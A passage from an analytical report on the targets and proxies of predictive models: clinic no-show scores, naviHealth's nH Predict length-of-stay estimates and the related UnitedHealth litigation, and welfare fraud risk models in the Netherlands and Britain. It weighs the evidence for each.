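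For Black patients, the model predicted about 14% fewer no-shows than occurred. Whether this hurts them depends on how the clinic uses the score. If it phones patients with high scores, Black patients will get fewer calls than their risk warrants, which is the kind of missed outreach Agovi and colleagues warn about. If the clinic double-books patients with high scores, the same error will spare some Black patients from sharing a slot.

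### Offering help instead

*Reducing Disparities in No Show Rates Using Predictive Model-Driven Live Appointment Reminders* (Tarabichi, Higginbotham and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system that treats many patients on low incomes. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023), the researchers selected adult internal-medicine patients with at least a 15% predicted chance of missing their appointment. Between January and September 2022, schedulers phoned a random selection of them. If a patient mentioned difficulty getting to the clinic, the scheduler could offer transport or a remote appointment.

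The calls improved attendance overall and helped Black patients most. The university reports a 36% reduction in no-show rates among Black patients who received a call. Its announcement omits the underlying rates and any figure for patients as a whole, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Tarabichi had worried that automated reminders were not reaching everyone, because minority patients in the area had less access to reliable internet and were less likely to use the online patient portal.

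*Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* (Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, using automated calls, which cost much less than calls from staff. The team first surveyed 186 people who had missed appointments. The most common reason, given by 22%, was not knowing about the appointment. The team then randomly assigned 59,994 high-risk patients to receive either text reminders alone or text reminders plus an automated call that let them confirm, cancel or reschedule.

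The no-show rate was 11.3% with texts alone and 9.6% with the added call. The share of appointments completed rose from 75.9% to 77.8%, or about one more completed visit for every 53 patients in the call group. The increase was largest among Black patients, which narrowed an existing gap. Penn then extended the calls to its whole system, and the improvement lasted through six months of follow-up.

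Penn Medicine used Epic's no-show model, the same product that had worried the UCSF team, to select patients with a predicted risk above 15% for this trial. Those who got only texts missed 11.3% of their appointments, so the scores may have been too high here as well, although the text reminders could explain some of the difference. A patient whose score is too high gets an unnecessary phone call in this programme, but would get a worse slot in a double-booking programme.

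Oikonomidi and colleagues reviewed eight controlled studies of actions based on no-show models. Their results were mostly encouraging for outreach and unclear for overbooking:

| Action for patients at high predicted risk | No-show rate relative to usual practice | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Text reminder (1 trial) | 9% lower | High |
| Phone call (3 trials) | 39% lower (median) | Moderate |
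| Calls from a *patient navigator*, who helps with obstacles to attending (1 trial) | 45% lower | Moderate |
| Overbooking (3 studies) | No combined estimate | Very low, for its effect on attendance |

A lower no-show rate does not always mean that more patients get care. Oikonomidi and colleagues concluded from the one trial with usable attendance data that phone calls probably do not increase attendance. The likely explanation is that a call prompts some people to cancel, and a cancelled visit does not count as a no-show. An early cancellation still helps the clinic, which can offer the slot to someone else. But a clinic that cares whether its patients get treatment should count completed visits, as Penn did.

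Outreach can also help some groups more than others. In the patient-navigator trial, attendance improved significantly among English speakers but not speakers of other languages, and among White and African American patients but not Hispanic or Asian patients. The review found no study that directly compared targeted reminders with reminders for everyone, so it is unclear how much the prediction adds.

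Reminders also can't fix some of the causes of missed visits. *Nudging New York* analysed 53,149 visits to community clinics in New York City and found that reminders had minimal effect overall. The strongest predictor of a no-show was whether the patient had an assigned regular provider, followed by the time between booking and the appointment. The clinic has some control over both. A no-show score therefore partly reflects how long the clinic made the patient wait for an appointment, rather than just the patient's reliability.

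### Why an unbiased model does not settle the matter

In 2025, a team led by Wen-Jan Tuan at Penn State College of Medicine published a model based on more than 1.1 million appointments at 15 family clinics in Pennsylvania. Medical Economics' *Can AI predict no-shows before they happen?* (2025) reports that the team found no significant bias by sex, race or ethnicity. The article also gives the model's accuracy as 85.2%, but HealthDay's *Model Developed for Predicting Missed Appointments in Primary Care* (2025) shows that this is a ranking score of 0.852. The difference matters because patients missed only 6.9% of the appointments, so predicting that every patient would attend would be right about 93% of the time.

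The bias test measured whether the model predicted equally well for each group, which matters especially after the uneven results for Epic's model in Texas. But if groups miss appointments at different rates, an equally accurate model will give them different scores. *Personal, health system, and geosocial disparities in appointment nonadherence*, a study of family clinics in south-central Pennsylvania, found that the odds of a no-show were 1.24 to 1.65 times as high for ethnic minority groups as for White patients. They were 1.64 times as high for patients on Medicaid as for those with commercial insurance. These figures are adjusted for other personal, medical and geographical differences.

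In a hypothetical clinic, every patient in one group has a 30% chance of missing a visit and every patient in another has a 10% chance. A perfect model gives them these scores. The scheduler double-books the first group, so its members wait an average of 0.35 of a slot when they come, while the second group doesn't wait. An auditor who checked only the predictions would find nothing wrong. If the clinic used the same scores to decide whom to phone, the first group would get more help. Tuan's team had uses like this in mind, including customised reminders, help with transport and earlier appointments for patients at high risk.

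Other developers now also try to steer clinics towards supportive uses. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* (Alananzeh, Khabaz and Liu, 2026) calls for safeguards so that prediction leads to more support and does not restrict access. Azara Healthcare tells customers that they are not meant to use its tool to "overbook blindly". The tool leaves out race, ethnicity and location but uses past no-shows, so a clinic that ignored the advice could still reproduce much of the disparity.

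### How serious the harm is

The best-documented harm in this case is a longer wait, and the evidence for it is limited to schedules computed from one clinic's records. A longer wait is less serious than missing out on a care-management place, but it can cost an hourly worker some pay. Because past no-shows raise a patient's score, the same people are also likely to get the worse slots repeatedly.

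The harm would be much greater if longer waits made patients give up on care. Samorani's *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, an earlier version of the scheduling study, suggests that a bad experience may make patients less engaged and lead to more no-shows. *Preventing patient absenteeism* (2015) raises a similar worry about clinics that overbook at a fixed rate. Neither paper tested the idea, and The Regulatory Review also describes the vicious cycle only as a possibility.

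*Longer Appointment Duration Reduces Future Missed Appointments in Safety-Net Clinics* (2025) found that patients at a network of community clinics in Texas were less likely to miss later appointments if their earlier ones had lasted longer. Double booking could plausibly shorten visits, because a clinician may have to see two people in the time meant for one. But the study was observational and concerned the length of visits, not time in the waiting room, so it provides only limited, indirect evidence that double booking causes people to miss care.

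The usual target could also hide such an effect. When Agovi and colleagues tested Epic's model, they compared no-shows with all other outcomes, including "left without being seen". A patient who arrives, waits an hour and goes home untreated is therefore in the same category as one who saw the doctor. Clinics that record this outcome separately could check whether it is more common among double-booked patients.

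Overbooking also has benefits, some of which go to the patients it might otherwise harm. *Preventing patient absenteeism* projected that predictive overbooking could raise the use of a veterans' endoscopy clinic from 62% to 97% of its capacity. In one of the trials that Oikonomidi and colleagues reviewed, another endoscopy clinic used likely no-shows to open up "fast track" appointments. Patients could be seen within two weeks instead of waiting more than 30 days, but they had no exact time and risked a long wait on the day. African American patients were about twice as likely as White patients to accept. Unlike patients who are double-booked without being told, those who accepted had agreed to risk a long wait at the clinic in return for earlier care. The clinic ran roughly half an hour longer on fast-track days.

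## Predicted length of stay and the end of paid care

An older American who has had a stroke or broken a hip often goes from the hospital to a *skilled nursing facility*, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or therapy. Traditional Medicare covers up to 100 days there if the patient still needs that level of care. More than half of the people eligible for Medicare now belong to *Medicare Advantage* plans, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member to cover the same basic care. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), put the average cost of a stay at about $14,650, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of care at home. An insurer saves a lot of money when patients go home sooner.

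Predicting how long a stay will last seems low-stakes, because a family can use the predicted discharge date to order a wheelchair ramp or arrange a home nurse. Several insurers relied on nH Predict, a tool made by naviHealth, which manages care after hospital for Medicare Advantage plans. In May 2020, naviHealth became part of Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that also sold the cost score. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health-news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth's managers were treating the predicted date as the date to stop paying. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reprints their four articles.

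### What a length of stay records

Medicare pays for a stay in a skilled nursing facility for as long as the patient needs skilled care every day and can, in practice, get it only as an inpatient there. Databases record the day the patient left, but none records the day the patient stopped meeting this test.

Ziad Obermeyer, first author on the cost-score study, told Ross and Herman that "length of stay is not some biological variable." A patient with a healthy spouse and no stairs at home can leave earlier than an equally weak patient who lives alone. Other patients leave because they cannot afford to stay.

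Payment rules also lengthen or shorten stays. A facility paid by the day has a reason to keep patients longer. Tom Scully, the former head of Medicare who founded naviHealth, recalled that many patients on private plans used to spend 20 days in a nursing home because the rules allowed it. Stays get shorter when an insurer stops paying. Suppose three similar patients need 14, 20 and 38 days to recover, and their insurer stops paying after 20. If the third patient goes home then, the database will show stays of 14, 20 and 20 days. The average recorded stay is 18 days, although the patients needed an average of 24.

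A model trained on these records will predict 18 days for the next such patient. It will look accurate as long as insurers keep stopping payment on day 20, which is another case of decision dependency. NaviHealth told STAT that its database includes other Medicare Advantage members but would not describe the sources in detail. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many recorded stays ended because the patient recovered and how many because an insurer stopped paying.

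Even with perfect records, a prediction of this kind is an average, which makes it a poor cut-off. Suppose the model has identical data on ten patients. Eight need 14 days, and two who develop infections need 29. The average is 17 days, so a prediction of 17 is calibrated for the group. If the insurer stops paying for each patient after day 17, eight have already gone home and the other two lose 12 days of paid care each. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician at Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, told Ross and Herman that the neediest patients would suffer from such a system, and that nobody can know at admission what will happen later.

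### From an estimate to a review date

NaviHealth's care coordinators are nurses, therapists and other licensed health workers. To run nH Predict, they entered a patient's main diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation. They also answered questions about the patient's daily life, such as how much help the patient needed to eat with a spoon or get to the toilet. The tool then searched a database of 6 million patients for similar cases and produced a six-page report.

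According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the report estimates how much the patient will improve, how much therapy and help at home they will need, their risk of returning to hospital, where they are likely to go next, and how long they will stay.

In 2019 naviHealth's tool predicted a stay of 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17. According to her medical notes from that month, she could not dress herself, use the bathroom or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. This happened before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, so the link between the estimate and the end of payment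 did not begin with UnitedHealth.

A coordinator could extend a patient's coverage but not deny it. If the coordinator doubted that the patient still qualified, one of naviHealth's physicians, called medical directors, decided whether to issue a denial. UnitedHealth's lawyers put the current staff at about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. They also acknowledge that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date of each review, when they either extend the stay or refer the case to a medical director. They add that the coordinator makes the final decision on the schedule.

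Both sides therefore agree that the estimate influences when someone asks whether to stop paying. Ross and Herman obtained a training document that instructed coordinators to mention the tentative discharge date on their first visit, so that a denial would not surprise the patient, and to discuss it again 24 to 48 hours before the denial. If a nurse objected that the patient was not safe to leave, the document suggested replying that the estimate already accounted for severity by comparing similar patients, and asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said that the script was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. But the question puts the burden of proof on the patient, even though a good average will still be wrong for many individuals.

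### How the forecast became a quota

Internal documents show that in 2022 naviHealth gave coordinators a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted days. For 2023 it lowered the target to less than 1%. The target applied to all of a coordinator's patients together, so if the tool predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 2023 target allowed them fewer than 101 days in total.

In theory, this is milder than a deadline for each patient. In the earlier example, the tool would predict a total of 170 days for the ten patients, and they would need exactly 170. The two with infections could stay for 29 days because the other eight left early. If the predictions are right on average and the group is very large, long and short stays cancel out and the target does no harm.

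One coordinator's caseload is too small for chance variation in patients' stays to average out to within 1% of the predicted total. A coordinator who spoke to STAT had 27 patients. Suppose their predicted stays average 17 days and the actual stays vary around the predictions with a standard deviation of eight days. The predicted total is 459 days, and the coordinator can exceed it by only about 4.6 days without missing the target. But chance alone will typically move the total by about 42 days (8 × √27). A coordinator who let every patient leave exactly when ready would miss the target about 46% of the time. Even with 400 patients over a year, the coordinator would miss it about a third of the time. Coordinators can meet such a target reliably only by changing when patients leave.

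Former coordinators described pressure to do this. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this target, and for late paperwork. One of her patients, a 78-year-old man, could not yet climb the stairs in his home when his predicted date arrived. Her manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down the stairs on his bottom.

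The estimate could also conflict with a Medicare coverage rule. Medicare counts intravenous treatment as skilled care, yet in 2021 naviHealth employees complained in internal messages that patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics were losing coverage. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other care providers, told the Senate that a plan did not pay for a further 16 days of intravenous medicine prescribed to a patient with a predicted stay of 13.2 days.

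A quota of this kind also undermines the usual accuracy check, which compares predicted stays with actual ones. If staff end stays close to the predicted date, the tool will look accurate whatever the patients needed. When STAT investigated, naviHealth had published no study of how well nH Predict worked. A study of stays that naviHealth's own staff had managed would not have shown whether the predictions matched patients' needs.

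### UnitedHealth's answer

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and does not decide coverage. Its lawyers say that only medical directors deny coverage, and that these directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. The company told STAT that the 1% target was one of several measures and used company-wide data. It said that supervisors would look into the reasons if a coordinator missed the target, but would not apply the target to any individual patient's care.

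Parts of this answer are persuasive. Several former employees found the tool helpful and blamed the way managers applied it. Patients generally want to go home, and a long stay in a facility brings a risk of infection. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also cites studies in which Medicare Advantage patients used less care after leaving hospital and did as well as or better than other patients, although these comparisons mostly use data from 2018 or earlier. The length of similar patients' stays is a sensible thing to predict when planning a discharge, since a ramp that arrives three days early harms nobody.

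An estimate can still influence a physician who makes every decision. The predicted date helped determine when a case came up for review, and the target gave coordinators a reason not to ask for more time. One supervisor told employees that a physician who kept overruling them "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager said the company was unaware of this complaint and trained its physicians to read every document.

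The target is well documented, but the evidence for the pressure comes from the accounts of a few former employees. It is not known how often physicians refused coverage because of the estimate. No one seems to have published a comparison of predicted dates with denial dates for a large number of patients.

### The Senate's denial rates

The best-known figures from the Senate report concern a different decision, *prior authorization*, in which the insurer decides beforehand whether a patient may enter a facility. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, raised its refusal rate for facility care after a hospital stay from 8.7% of requests in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities alone, the rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6% over the same period.

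The subcommittee's staff link the rise to naviHealth, which they say began managing this care for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage members in 2021. UnitedHealth's lawyers say naviHealth started working for these plans in July 2019. If the lawyers are right, most of the rise came well after naviHealth started, since the overall rate was still only 10.9% in 2020. UnitedHealthcare was also testing other software at the time, including a model that led to more refusals in early tests.

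A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 describes a coordinator using nH Predict to choose the best place for a patient after hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was mistaken if it implied that the tool decided admissions. The company's lawyers say coordinators have not used nH Predict in any part of these reviews since May 2023, which suggests that they used it in some way before then. The figures are good evidence that UnitedHealthcare became much stricter about admissions, but they cannot show how much nH Predict contributed or how often the company ended a stay too early.

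### What the 90% figure measures

News stories and social media posts often give nH Predict a "90% error rate". Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces the figure to a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of denials were reversed when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Applied to 100,000 denials, these figures give:

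| Outcome | Number of denials | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 180 | 0.18% |
| Appealed and upheld | 20 | 0.02% |
| Never appealed | 99,800 | 99.8% |

Only 0.18% of denials are known to have been reversed. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

The 90% reversal rate is a poor guide to the denials that nobody appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the rate too high for everyone else. But the sickest patients may have little of the energy and help that an appeal takes. Some patients also won an appeal and received another denial within days, so one person can account for several reversals.

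Early appeals can also reach the wrong answer. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying soon afterwards and rejected her first appeal, and an outside reviewer rejected her second. By the time a judge ruled that the insurer should pay in full, she had a bill of almost $40,000. Counting reversals after only the second appeal would have classified her denial as correct.

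The 0.2% figure is doubtful as well. Ross and Herman report that patients in Medicare Advantage plans filed more than 227,000 fast-track appeals against the end of rehabilitation coverage in 2022. If these were 0.2% of all such denials, insurers would have issued more than 113 million of them, in a programme with about 31 million members. Either the patients in the lawsuit appealed far less often than others, or the figure describes some other kind of denial. Potter reports that about 12% of prior authorization denials in 2023 were appealed, and that more than 80% of those were reversed. At those rates, nearly 10% of all denials were reversed on appeal, compared with 0.18% under the lawsuit's figures.

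A more reliable method is to have experts review a sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. Federal inspectors did this for prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019. According to the Senate report, they found that 13% of the denied requests should have been approved. This figure cannot be applied to nH Predict, because it covers many insurers and a different decision. But it suggests that the error rate among all denials can be far below the reversal rate among appeals.

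### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter writes that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota federal court in November 2023. Georgetown Law lists their original claims as breach of contract, breach of the implied duty of good faith, unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith.

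In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the case because federal Medicare law overrides such claims. The claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the question is whether they did or nH Predict replaced them. The court does not have to decide whether the tool's estimates were accurate or whether any patient needed more care, so UnitedHealth could win even if the estimates were poor or lose even if they were accurate.

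UnitedHealth wanted to begin with the named plaintiffs' own cases, but Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025. On 9 March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over a wide range of documents, some going back to January 2017. They include:

- all documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict, including its purpose and expected benefits
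- policies and training on coverage in skilled nursing facilities
- projected savings from the purchase of naviHealth
- records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators and medical directors
- documents from government investigations and from UnitedHealth's internal AI review board.

The company must also name the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The company does not have to hand over the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines. The plaintiffs may learn much about how managers used the estimate, but they cannot test the prediction target as Obermeyer's team did with the cost score.

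UnitedHealth could not meet the original deadline of 30 March. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company's lawyers blamed the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting records going back nearly nine years.

UnitedHealth then asked to add a defence based on the *filed-rate doctrine*, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The doctrine matters here because the plaintiffs say they overpaid. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), their lawyers argue that members paid premiums for a promised review process and got nH Predict instead. They also objected that the new defence came only weeks before their expert evidence was due. At a hearing on 1 September 2026, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer. The *Minute Entry* (2026) also moved the plaintiffs' expert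 deadline to 14 October and gave both sides until 14 September to propose changes to the other dates.

*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent a class and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Either date may have changed since September. Humana, another naviHealth customer, faces a similar class action, in which the plaintiffs' expert reports were due on 15 October 2026 (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

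### A hospital that found the problem first

*A fairer way forward for AI in health care* (Linda Nordling, Nature, 2019) describes a related problem that data scientists at the University of Chicago's hospitals ran into while trying to help patients leave sooner. Starting in late 2017, the team used several years of patient records to predict which patients would be ready for early discharge, so that the hospital could assign case managers to them first. Case managers deal with practical obstacles, such as a lack of transport or home equipment, that can keep patients in hospital after their treatment has finished.

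The team began with clinical data and then added other information. A patient's postcode was one of the best predictors of length of stay. People from poor, mostly African American neighbourhoods stayed longer than people from richer, mostly white ones, and the team did not know why. The patients from poorer neighbourhoods may have arrived sicker or had more trouble arranging care at home.

Including the postcode would have made the predictions more accurate. It would also have sent case managers to patients from richer neighbourhoods, because the model would have expected them to leave early. Patients who needed more help to get home would have moved down the list. The team discovered this before the hospital used the model, because they looked at which inputs mattered and asked why an address should predict how long a patient stays.

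As with the personal characteristics in Epic's no-show model, removing the postcode would only partly solve the problem, because this model would still favour people who were likely to leave early anyway. A case manager can do most for patients who are medically ready to leave but are waiting for something. A better target would therefore be the number of days a patient spends in hospital after becoming medically ready to leave, if the hospital recorded it.

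The discovery also depended on postcodes being easy to interpret, because people who know Chicago can see what a list of them has in common. If the model had received the same information through hundreds of billing codes, no single input would have stood out, and the team might not have asked who would get the help.

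## Incorrect claims as a stand-in for welfare fraud

Welfare agencies receive more claims than their staff can examine closely, so some use a risk score to choose which files a caseworker should check. As with nH Predict, the score prompts a review and an official makes the decision. The stakes therefore look low, since a wrong score means that a caseworker reads a file that is in order and the claimant perhaps waits a little longer. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) relies on this distinction between flagging a claim and deciding it. In October 2026 it told a member of parliament that it does not use AI to "refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026).

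### Fraud, error and what the files record

Fraud requires intent, and a benefit file contains no entry for intent. Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) describes how DWP sorts overpayments. In the NAO's *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026), the categories are:

- *Fraud*: the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information, or failed to report a change, and DWP suspects that they meant to deceive. DWP estimates this at £6.8 billion for 2025–26.
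- *Claimant error*: the claimant did the same things, but DWP believes they had no such intent. The estimate is £2.0 billion.
- *Official error*: DWP or another public body made the mistake.

A parent who forgets to report a pay rise and a parent who hides one leave the same figures in the database. Someone has to infer which parent was dishonest, so even a file marked "fraud" records an official's suspicion.

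By the NAO's figures, claimant error accounts for almost a quarter of the money that DWP overpays through claimant fraud and error combined. A model that predicted these overpayments perfectly would still flag many people whom DWP does not suspect of fraud. That is fine if DWP only wants to correct its payments, since the model's target is then close to the intended one. It becomes dangerous when officials treat a high score as a sign of dishonesty.

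Labels from past investigations depend on whom investigators chose to investigate and how thoroughly, as well as on what the claimants did.

### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch childcare benefit covers up to 96% of a low-income family's day-care costs and about a third of a high-income family's. The tax authorities pay it in advance, work out the correct amount afterwards and reclaim any excess. Few parents can predict their income and childcare hours exactly, so overpayments are a normal part of the scheme.

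In 2013 the authorities introduced a risk classification model to help fight fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it scored applications and renewals by the risk that they were inaccurate. A self-learning component adjusted the model from experience, without a programmer specifying each change. A model trained to detect inaccurate applications will give high risk scores to people who tend to make mistakes on forms. They may include parents with irregular working hours or poor Dutch, whether or not they have ever tried to cheat.

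One of the inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants who were not Dutch got higher scores. Amnesty takes this as evidence that the people behind the system believed some nationalities were more prone to fraud. Another input came from a blacklist kept by the tax authorities. An article in the AI Incident Database reports that being on this list raised a parent's score in the childcare system, and that people could not find out why they were on it. An official's unexplained suspicion could therefore lead another official to investigate a parent.

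The model sent high-scoring applications to a civil servant, who could not see what had produced the scores. The authorities suspended a family's payments as soon as the model selected its application, so even a family whose claim was entirely correct lost its benefit before anyone had read the file.

### From a mistake to an accusation

The official then asked the parents for more evidence. Many parents asked what was missing or wrong, but Amnesty International found that the authorities consistently refused to explain. A missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parents' own contribution was enough for the authorities to reclaim all the benefits already paid and stop future ones. Officials could label a parent a fraudster for any error, however small.

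Under another rule, the authorities in effect used the size of the sum as a proxy for a parent's intent. If a parent labelled a fraudster had received more than €10,000 in a year, or had to repay more than €3,000 in total, the authorities recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking. That parent could no longer repay in instalments.

This second proxy especially disadvantaged poor families. Suppose two families each spend €12,000 a year on day care. The low-income family can receive €11,520 and exceeds the €10,000 limit by using the benefit as intended. The high-income family receives about €4,000, so it would be caught only if it had to repay most of that.

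The authorities also had to show that their fraud detection paid for itself, which rewarded them for recovering money whether or not the accusations were right. Parents faced demands for tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages broke down. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

### How much the model contributed

The harsh enforcement began in 2011, two years before the model was introduced, so the scandal would probably have happened without it. Amnesty International describes the model as a "small but important" part of the affair. The recovery rules and the officials who applied them turned small mistakes into ruinous debts. The model influenced which families were affected, and it made families without Dutch citizenship more likely to be among them.

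A better model might not have helped much. Removing nationality would have made the selection less discriminatory, but the model would still have predicted incorrect claims, which was the wrong target for a system that punished people for fraud. Even if its predictions had been perfect, it would have found more parents with a missing signature, and officials could still have called them fraudsters.

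The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all childcare benefit applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that the authorities were up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for supervision (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022). The figure covers the authorities' whole approach to supervision, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from the model.

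A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the victims had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper" handling of data on applicants' dual nationality. The use of nationality is easier to identify and prove than a badly chosen target. The authority announced another penalty in April 2022 over the blacklist.

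Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) urged governments everywhere to stop using nationality and ethnicity to score people for fraud. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a Dutch commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, citing the risk of discrimination.

### Britain's model for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit can ask for an *advance*, a loan to cover bills until their first payment arrives. DWP used to meet every applicant in person before paying. After it began accepting applications online, the number of false applications rose, and by the end of 2019 it suspected fraud in almost 100,000 cases. It then introduced a model that scores each request before payment. An employee reviews requests with high scores and approves or declines them. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare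 Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says the model scores almost a million requests a year.

Accounts of the prediction target differ. Coston writes that DWP used any inaccuracy in a claim as its proxy outcome, which mixes deliberate fraud with honest mistakes. A redacted DWP data protection assessment describes a narrower target, saying the department trained the model on older claims that a fraud investigator had judged to be advances fraud or not. In the public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP says only that the target is "based on historic Advances outcome data" and withholds any description of the training data.

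The data protection assessment is the more direct evidence, though the target may have changed since DWP wrote it. An investigator's judgement is a better label for fraud than an error in the claim, because the investigator at least considered whether the claimant was dishonest. But it is still a judgement, and DWP warns in the same assessment that the historical data may contain "socially constructed biases, inaccuracies and mistakes".

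### The disparities DWP found

In February 2024 DWP compared how the model treated different groups. It later released the analysis to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, after a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP had blacked out the details, so readers could not tell which ages or nationalities were worse off.

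In July 2025, DWP published a fuller analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, covering requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It gives two ratios for each group. The first compares how often the model referred the group's requests to an employee. The second compares how often the employee then refused the advance, in which case DWP counts the referral as correct.

| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was "correct" |
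|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The results for older claimants are the clearest sign of a fault. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and employees refused a much smaller share of those referrals. DWP acknowledged that the model was not working as well as it expected for some age groups and promised to retrain it. (The ratio for people over 65 was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.)

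The evidence is less clear for non-UK nationals. If the model referred 100 of 10,000 requests from UK nationals and employees refused 30 of those, it would refer 227 of 10,000 requests from non-UK nationals and employees would refuse about 66 of those. A referral is about equally likely to end in refusal in both groups, which is roughly what an accurate model should produce. But about 161 non-UK nationals with acceptable requests would go through an extra check, compared with 70 UK nationals.

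DWP also argues that fraudsters lie about who they are, so these figures describe the details given on the requests, which may not be true of the people who made them. If a criminal gang invents foreign claimants, the model will rate genuine foreign claimants as riskier. This is a reasonable explanation of how the disparity could arise, but the extra checks are no less of a burden on the genuine claimants.

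The department's test for these ratios is weak because it passes any group whose ratios are both above 1 or both below 1, however far apart they are. Couples pass because the model refers them slightly less often and employees also refuse them less often. Yet if employees refused 40% of referred single claimants, they would refuse only about 10% of referred couples, so about nine in ten of those couples would have had nothing wrong with their request. This gap should be investigated, though it does not prove that the scores for couples are too high, since an accurate model can produce it if more single claimants have very high scores.

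A deeper problem with all these figures is that DWP measures the model against its own employees' decisions. It describes refused requests as ones that a human decision maker "confirmed to be fraudulent", but an employee might also refuse a request because a genuine claimant could not produce a document in time. If employees were too suspicious of foreign claimants, the extra refusals would make the model's referrals of foreigners look more accurate.

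DWP could not test for bias by race or sex because too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional equality questions. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes Amnesty's warning to Parliament that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

### The defence that a human decides

DWP's main safeguard is that an employee reviews the evidence and decides on every request the model refers. The 2024 analysis did not mention automation bias, people's tendency to trust computer output, and Computer Weekly got no reply when it asked about this. The 2025 assessment addresses the concern better by explaining that employees do not see the score or know that the model made the referral. They also receive a random sample of requests that the model scored as low-risk, so they can infer little from a referral alone.

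The harm to a genuine claimant also seems small. When an employee approves a referred request, the delay is typically one day. A refusal does not end the person's main Universal Credit claim, and they can ask for an advance again. The British and Dutch models both predict roughly whether a claim looks wrong, but the Dutch response was far harsher. The authorities stopped a family's payments when it was selected and sometimes reclaimed years of benefit.

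The one-day figure leaves out genuine claimants whom an employee refuses by mistake. DWP counts them among the model's successes, but they may be the people the model harms most, because they needed the advance to live on. Nobody has published an estimate of how many there are.

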